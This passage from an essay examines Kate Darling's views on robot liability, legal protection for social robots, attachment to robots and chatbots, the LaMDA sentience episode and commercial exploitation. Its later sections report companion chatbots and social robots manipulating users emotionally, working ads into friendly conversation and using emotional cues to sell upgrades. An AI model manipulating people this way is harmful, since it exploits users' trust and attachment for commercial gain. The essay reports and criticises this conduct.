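But an ox has no manufacturer, and Darling wants to hold manufacturers responsible. This makes little difference with Waymo, because the same company develops the driving system and runs the service, but it matters a great deal for a privately owned car that does most of its own driving. A rule modeled on animals would make the owner liable, and the owner is often the driver. Darling told Science Friday that the danger was that the law would blame a driver who had to watch the road all the time while the robot did 99 percent of the work. The analogy rules out blaming the robot, but it doesn't determine which human should be liable. In a passage of the book that InsideHook quotes, Darling denies that the law should handle robots just as it handles animals.

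Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, think the comparison is unnecessary here. They argue that robots are manufactured products with some unpredictability, and that the law can treat them as such. They say an owner only trains an animal, whereas people create everything in a robot and understand its circuitry completely. Danaher doubts that people understand robots this well, since large teams build them from existing components and some of the software is opaque even to experts. He thinks the analogy can still persuade someone who believes that a robot's autonomy excuses its maker. All of them want people to be liable, but Johnson and Verdicchio's argument places liability more directly on the manufacturer.

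### Legal protection for robots

When Fridman asked in 2020 whether robots should have rights, Darling said she had started out sharing his view. She saw no fundamental difference between technology and human consciousness, and so no reason to deny machines the same rights once they reached a human level. Then she realized that this was a question for the far future, and that a question about rights might arise much sooner, while machines are still "really dumb", because of how people perceive them.

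She had already changed her mind by 2012, when she presented the paper that Robohub called "Extending Legal Rights to Social Robots". The version published in the book *Robot Law* (2016) has "Protection" in its title instead of "Rights". "Protection" better describes the proposal, which would limit what people may do to certain robots, as laws against animal abuse do.

Darling's argument begins with how societies choose which animals to protect. She says hardly anyone cared about whales until somebody recorded them singing. People found the songs beautiful, and the Save the Whales movement of the 1970s followed. In her 2012 article based on the paper, *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, she adds that many Americans oppose eating horses but not cows, although no biological difference justifies this. She concludes that people protect the animals they relate to, whatever principles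 they believe they hold. People also relate to social robots, so they may someday want to protect those too.

Property law lets an owner protect her horse from other people, but societies also forbid owners to mistreat their own animals. Darling gives several reasons for a similar rule about robots. Small children may not grasp the difference between a robotic pet and a live one, so a child who learns to kick the robot could do the same to an animal. A child who loves a robot could be traumatized by seeing older children torture it. Darling also uses Kant's argument that people who are cruel to animals become harsher toward other people. These are reasons to protect robots indirectly, for the sake of people, so they don't require robots to have *moral status*, the standing of a being whose interests count for their own sake.

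She acknowledges the difficulties in the article. She suggests defining a social robot as a physical object that has some autonomous behavior and was specifically designed to interact socially with humans. This would exclude the landmine robot that the colonel pitied, because nobody designed it to be sociable, and the definition might also be too broad. Lawmakers would have to define mistreatment, and limits on how owners use their property could discourage investment in research. At the Berkman Center, a lawyer, Andy Sellars, asked whether people would worry as much about someone torturing stuffed animals. She answered that the psychologist Sherry Turkle had found that children distinguish between stuffed animals and robots.

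The comparison of horses and cows supports her argument better than the whale story does. Whale song moved people, but it may also have convinced them that whales were more intelligent and sensitive than they had thought. If so, they were applying a principle about animal minds to new evidence, and their response is weaker evidence that they will protect a machine they know to be mindless. With horses and cows, people know the relevant facts and still treat the animals differently.

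Even a sound historical argument would predict only what people will do. Darling has become more explicit about this over time. The abstract of the 2012 paper, which barnoldlaw (2012) quotes, calls the analysis "descriptive" and offers it as a basis for discussing what the law should be. She was sometimes less restrained in her talks. At the Berkman Center, she recalled a woman who had asked whether having no problem with torturing a robot made her a bad person, and Darling said yes.

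In 2021 she told Selinger that people would probably pass laws against violence to some lifelike robots, and agreed that which ones would depend on arbitrary triggers such as cuteness. "I'm not saying it's the best path," she added. She told Kozlov that people might come to care more about a fluffy robot seal than about a living slug, and called this hypocrisy. She had also become more skeptical of the Kantian argument. She told Selinger that animal rights activists of the 1800s had claimed, without any evidence, that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people. The claim caught on because people were prejudiced against the lower classes, whom they accused of beating their animals. Its success shows that such an argument can win protection for robots whether or not it is true.

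### Objections to protecting robots

Johnson and Verdicchio reject the animal analogy as a basis for giving robots moral status, because animals suffer and robots do not. Danaher replies that nobody can observe another creature's feelings directly, so behavior is the best evidence, and a robot that consistently behaved as if it were sentient should have moral status. Darling's argument doesn't depend on which side is right, because she agrees that today's robots feel nothing and bases her case for protecting them on how it affects people.

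Another of Johnson and Verdicchio's objections does apply to Darling's argument. If cruelty to humanoid robots turned out to make people crueler, the law could require companies to make robots that look less human and show no signs of suffering, instead of restricting how people treat them. The debate about animals lacks this option because no one can redesign a dog so that it doesn't suffer. When Freethink raised the possibility of less lifelike robots, Darling said, "We can try," but pointed out that people feel bad even for a stuck Roomba. Wieringa's shaking experiments give Johnson and Verdicchio some support, since most participants had no problem shaking a robot that made no pitiful sounds. Changing the design would probably not end people's sympathy for robots, but it might remove much of the reason for a law against mistreating them.

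Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk object to debating robot rights at all. In *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020), they argue that robots are not the kind of thing that can have rights or be denied them, and that the debate draws attention away from people whom AI already harms through bias, exploited labor and the loss of privacy. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), they and a third author warn that such rights could "immunize from legal accountability" the AI and robotics that do this harm.

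The warning about accountability applies much more to the European proposal than to Darling's, since a ban on torturing robotic pets would not make robots liable. The MIT Press Reader adds that giving a robot one legal right does not mean giving it the vote. The objection about attention is harder to answer. Lawmakers have limited time, and Darling says that evidence of harm from robot abuse is missing, while Birhane and van Dijk are concerned with harms that people already suffer.

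## Emotional attachment, claims of sentience and commercial manipulation

Darling also worries about harms people already suffer, especially from companies that profit from their attachment to machines. She doesn't think the attachment itself is a problem. On Mindscape she told Carroll that she disagrees with people who want to educate everyone out of treating robots as living things, and that she loves it when a child's first instinct is to be kind to a Roomba.

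### Robots as companions

Darling has argued against the common fear that robots will replace friends and partners. She told Fridman on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020 that a person has room for family, friends, pets and robots, and that each can be valuable in a different way. She said people rarely discuss robots "filling a hole where there's nothing". In the 2022 episode, she said that before her second child was born, she couldn't imagine loving it as much as the first, but that she loves them equally. She concluded that love is "not zero sum" and that nobody needs to feel threatened by love for a machine.

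Her best example is Paro, a furry robot shaped like a baby harp seal, which nursing homes use with dementia patients. It makes small movements and sounds and responds when someone strokes it. Darling told Carroll that other people do everything for these patients, so it is good for them to feel they are nurturing something. Staff have used the seal instead of medication to calm distressed patients. She knows some people find this creepy, but says the seal is a substitute for animal therapy, not human care, in places that can't use real animals.

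The psychologist Sherry Turkle objects to this kind of comfort. In a 2012 TED talk, she described an older woman who had lost a child and was talking to a robot seal that seemed to follow the conversation. The robot comforted her, and many people found this amazing, but Turkle was troubled that the woman was trying to make sense of her life with a machine that had no experience of life.

Darling raised a similar objection on Mindscape, that the experience isn't authentic because the patients aren't really nurturing anything. She replied that the seal is much better than what institutions do now, which is put old people in front of a television or medicate them. This is a good argument for choosing the seal over the television, but it doesn't answer Turkle, who was comparing the seal with a person who could listen. Darling partly agrees with Turkle. She told Carroll that people should do jobs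 that depend on human social skills, such as looking after children, and that some countries lack care workers because of their immigration policies.

The evidence for Paro, the robotic seal, is mixed. In a 2017 trial with 415 nursing home residents in Australia, Wendy Moyle and colleagues found that Paro improved mood and reduced agitation more than usual care did. Some residents got the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the working version did better only at getting people to engage with it, so it is unclear how much of the comfort comes from the robotics.

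Darling's other example is Jibo, a home robot with a swiveling head that she compared to the Pixar lamp. Its maker failed because most people didn't see why they needed the robot, but many buyers became very attached to it. She also told Carroll about a study in which autistic children spent half an hour a day for a month with robots, Jibos as she recalled, in their homes. The children's social skills improved, then declined after the researchers took the robots away. The study had only twelve children and no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the robot rather than daily practice. Darling also said that autistic children who play with a robot engage more with other people in the room. If this is true, it is better evidence that a robot need not displace people than her feelings about her own children are.

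Darling admits that attachment can be dangerous. Bomb-disposal units in Iraq and Afghanistan used the PackBot, made by iRobot, which also makes the Roomba. Soldiers named their robots, were upset when they broke and gave them funerals with gun salutes. Darling told Fridman that this was fine unless a soldier risked his life to save a robot meant to keep him out of danger. She gave no example of this happening. She thought the military might want to discourage attachment but didn't say how, and doing so would be difficult if people get attached even to a robot vacuum cleaner.

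### How language models changed her view

In 2020 Darling thought that speech usually made a robot seem less alive. She told Fridman that voice interfaces were "still very primitive", and that people can only keep up the illusion if the robot doesn't disappoint them. Alexa and Siri disappointed them whenever they gave a bad answer, but the robot baby seal never did because it doesn't talk. She said a robot's body could break the illusion in the same way. Her $100 robot cat disturbed her because she kept expecting it to move like a real cat, whereas hardly anyone has held a baby seal or knows how one should move.

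Fridman asked Darling how close a robot could come to filling the role of a husband in the next five or ten years. She said that at best people's relationships with robots would be more like those they have with pets. She had no doubt that somebody could fall in love with a robot, but thought recreating a kind of relationship people already have would be boring.

By October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Darling had changed her mind about large language models. "I did not anticipate those improving so quickly," she told Fridman. She had been arguing that designers should leave language out of social robots, but now she said it was "no longer disappointing". She expected that her children wouldn't remember a time before they could have conversations with artificial agents.

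Her view of love changed less. In 2022 she still thought that some people, perhaps many, would have romances with machines, and that these would be a new kind of relationship alongside human ones. A year later she sounded more certain. The headline of Pérez Colomé's El País interview, *Kate Darling, robot expert* (2023), quotes her as saying that we shouldn't laugh at people who fall in love with a machine, because "It's going to be all of us." In the same interview she called the future of AI "all so speculative".

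Her 2020 forecast was about robots and runs until 2030. It was too low as a forecast about artificial companions in general. 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports on a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33 percent had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice.

These companions also spread without bodies, although Darling had treated physical presence as a main reason people respond so strongly to robots. She has since given language more weight, writing in a WIRED essay that MIT News quotes that machines were "suddenly very skilled" at this social cue. She still considers embodiment relevant, and told Fridman in 2022 that research shows it can increase people's engagement with a device.

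### The engineer who thought LaMDA was sentient

Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who believed LaMDA was sentient, published conversations in June 2022 in which the model described having feelings. Darling told Fridman that she did not share Lemoine's belief, and that a machine can describe an experience without having it.

Her illustration came from Janelle Shane, who writes about the oddities of AI. Shane interviewed GPT-3, an older language model from OpenAI, about what it was like to be a squirrel. Its answers were that it ate nuts and ran around all day, and that doubters were welcome to come and see. Her interviews with GPT-3 as a flock of crows and as the algorithm that powers a Roomba were equally convincing.

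GPT-3 was not a squirrel, so it must have based its answers on what people had written about squirrels. LaMDA could likewise have based its account of feelings on what people have written about theirs. This removes Lemoine's main evidence, but it doesn't prove that LaMDA felt nothing. In 2021 Darling had told StarTalk that there is no good definition of consciousness, and that people are the sum of their parts, which could in theory be replicated. A conscious machine is therefore possible in her view, but she hasn't said how anyone would recognize one. Danaher's proposal to go by consistent behavior is hard to apply to a system that has learned from human descriptions of feelings.

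She doubted on StarTalk that recognizing consciousness would change much anyway, since it has not decided which animals people protect.

Darling objected to the way the technology press covered Lemoine. "It's not naive," she told Fridman. She said researchers in her own lab can be clinical about a robot they built, but when somebody brings in a different one, they say it's having fun. She thought some people would believe AI systems were sentient however they were designed, and said society had to acknowledge this belief and "even embrace" it.

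The lab story supports her point less well than it seems to, because a roboticist who says a robot is having fun will usually take it back when asked, whereas Lemoine meant what he said and acted on it. His mistake may still have begun with the same normal reaction, which is a good reason not to mock him.

She also noticed that Lemoine was worried Google owned a sentient being and was mistreating it, not that the system might mistreat people.

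### Selling things through a trusted machine

Darling herself worries about what a company could do to people through a machine they trust. She told Fridman that some of his listeners buy what he advertises because they trust him, even though they know he is paid. He replied that he has far more offers than he needs and picks sponsors he likes. She thought this was fine for a human, but a bot won't turn down a product just because it is bad for people. Virtual influencers in South Korea were already selling products in 2022.

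A social machine also collects personal data, because people will talk to it without caring or realizing that it records them. Fridman thought the answer was to ask for clear consent and let users delete everything. Darling said this works only to some extent, because companies combine data from many people and apply the patterns to others who may have shared nothing. At a conference, a woman in advertising analytics had told her that three unrelated questions were enough to work out which menstrual product someone used. Darling worries most about lenders who use such methods to sell "scammy loans" to people with low incomes. She has an Alexa because it is handy for ordering diapers, so she has little incentive to ask lawmakers to curb it.

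Software can adapt its persuasion to each of millions of customers at once. On Mindscape, Darling said that websites already use casino tricks to keep people clicking, and that a social robot would put such design "on steroids". Such a robot could also change what people want, so following their preferences would not rule out manipulation.

Users tend to see a robot as separate from the company that controls it, as Darling and her colleagues found in a study of children. In *Children's Perspectives of Advertising with Social Robots*, DiPaola, Ostrowski and colleagues (2022) had 62 children aged 9 to 12 design policies for how robots should be allowed to advertise. The children preferred robots that worked advertisements into casual conversation, which they thought would be more pleasant and relevant. Darling told Fridman that the alternative was a clearly marked advertisement from the company.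 Some of the children reasoned that the robot knew them better than the company did, so it would market only things they liked.

Children of this age usually understand that a television commercial is meant to sell them something, so their answers suggest that a friendly robot makes the selling harder to notice. DiPaola and colleagues asked about preferences and did not test whether the children would buy more. But the children preferred the more deceptive advertising, which shows why regulators can't simply give users the advertising they prefer.

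In 2022 Darling and DiPaola also worked on a draft paper, "LuLaRobot", for We Robot, a conference on robot law and policy. The title presumably refers to LuLaRoe, a clothing company whose sellers market to their friends. Fridman had found the draft online and liked its table comparing social robots with traditional media, personal selling, targeted advertisements and influencers. A person selling to a friend can be very persuasive, but can't do it automatically or collect data on a large scale. Social robots can do both, and they add personalized recommendations and a physical body. Darling called the combination a "really potent cocktail". The table doesn't show how much more people would buy from such a robot.

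Some of this no longer requires a physical robot. According to The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* (2026), Walmart, Amazon and Target already offer AI tools for shopping research, and companies are competing to build agents that also make the purchase.

Fridman suggested that people pay for a robot themselves instead of having advertisers fund it. Darling said that would be amazing, but doubted that companies would do this soon. Buying a disconnected object without a subscription seemed "almost old fashioned" to her. Charging users would remove advertisers' influence, but a company can also take advantage of users' attachment through the price.

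### What Aibo's owners pay for

Darling uses Sony's robot dog Aibo as her example. Sony released the original in the 1990s and later discontinued it, and people in Japan hold funerals in Buddhist temples for the ones nobody can repair. Darling owns the newer model, which can remember experiences and learn. Sony launched it in the United States in 2018 at $2,899, including three years of the cloud service that runs many of these features. She told Fridman that it cost about $3,000 and that the service was then about $300 a year. At her prices, and with the first three years of service included, someone who keeps the dog for ten years pays about $5,100.

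Darling thinks it is fair to charge for the service, because it costs money to run and people who don't use it shouldn't have to pay for it. But she asked whether a company could set the fee according to how much the owner loves the dog.

Suppose an owner thinks the cloud features are worth $300 a year, but would pay $1,000 to keep the dog she has grown attached to. If Sony raised the fee from $300 to $900 without improving the service or facing higher costs, it would be charging her an extra $600 for her attachment. She could have refused such a fee in the shop, but after three years she can't take the dog's memories to a cheaper supplier. A company that fixed its future fees at the time of sale would have much less power over her.

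Darling did not accuse Sony of doing this, and she wasn't sure it would be wrong. Fridman said companies can charge more for anything people love. She agreed, and added that owners now spend thousands of dollars on medical care to keep real dogs alive, which may exploit them or just give them what they want. But dog owners can usually choose between vets, while only Sony can provide Aibo's cloud service.

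### What has happened with companion chatbots

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, to stop collecting data from Italian users, saying the app was sending minors inappropriate messages. DiPaola and Calo (2023) report in *Socio-Digital Vulnerability* that Luka, apparently in response, ended erotic conversation on Replika. Darling wrote in her WIRED essay *It's No Wonder People Are Getting Emotionally Attached to Chatbots* that some users were so distraught that the moderators of a Reddit forum posted suicide-prevention information. Their distress shows how much power the company had over its users, and that a regulator can set off harm while trying to protect people.

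People can also get attached to chatbots that nobody sells as companions. According to WIRED's *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye* (2025), many users complained that OpenAI's GPT-5 was less friendly than its predecessor, and the company brought the old model back. The researcher Julian De Freitas told WIRED that people who feel connected with a chatbot are more likely to do what it asks or give it personal information. Darling's argument about marketing depends on both effects.

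The evidence on loneliness is less clear. In the Gallup study, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, which could mean that AI friends make people lonelier or that lonely people look for AI friends. But about 93 percent of all those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, which fits Darling's view that machines can add to human relationships.

A trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI has a similar problem. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less social with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so this result doesn't show that heavy use caused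 the loneliness. It does point to a weakness in Darling's argument about love. Even if loving a machine takes no love away from people, using it may leave less time for them.

Science Focus' *Dr Kate Darling* page summarizes Darling's column on therapy chatbots as saying that they could make mental health services easier to get, but that nobody knows yet whether the benefits justify the risks.

Darling is much firmer about companies that sell companionship. At Duke Sanford in 2026, she said that some companion apps had used emotional cues to sell paid upgrades. She called it "really dangerous and problematic" that people believe they are in a relationship with the AI agent. In 2022, she wanted society to embrace people's belief that machines are sentient. The two positions are compatible if the danger is that people forget the company behind the agent.

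Darling said at Duke that "the only way to address it is with regulation," because nobody else has an incentive to act. She spoke more favorably of companies in 2020, when she told Fridman that many sincerely wanted help from ethicists. Even then, she thought the free market failed when a company's interests differed from those of its customers, who know much less than the company does.

Some American states have begun to regulate companion chatbots. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to tell users, in some circumstances, that they are talking to a machine, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. California adds protections for minors, including reminders to take a break. As enacted, neither law limits what a company may charge users who have become attached to a chatbot, or what it may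 sell through the chatbot's conversations.

Darling's work suggests that telling people they are talking to a machine may not do much, because people respond socially to machines even when they know. In the study she described at Duke, only lessons that covered companies' incentives affected children's trust. A 2025 Utah law comes closer to addressing her concern by requiring chatbots to label advertisements in a conversation and disclose who is paying for them, but it applies only to mental health chatbots.
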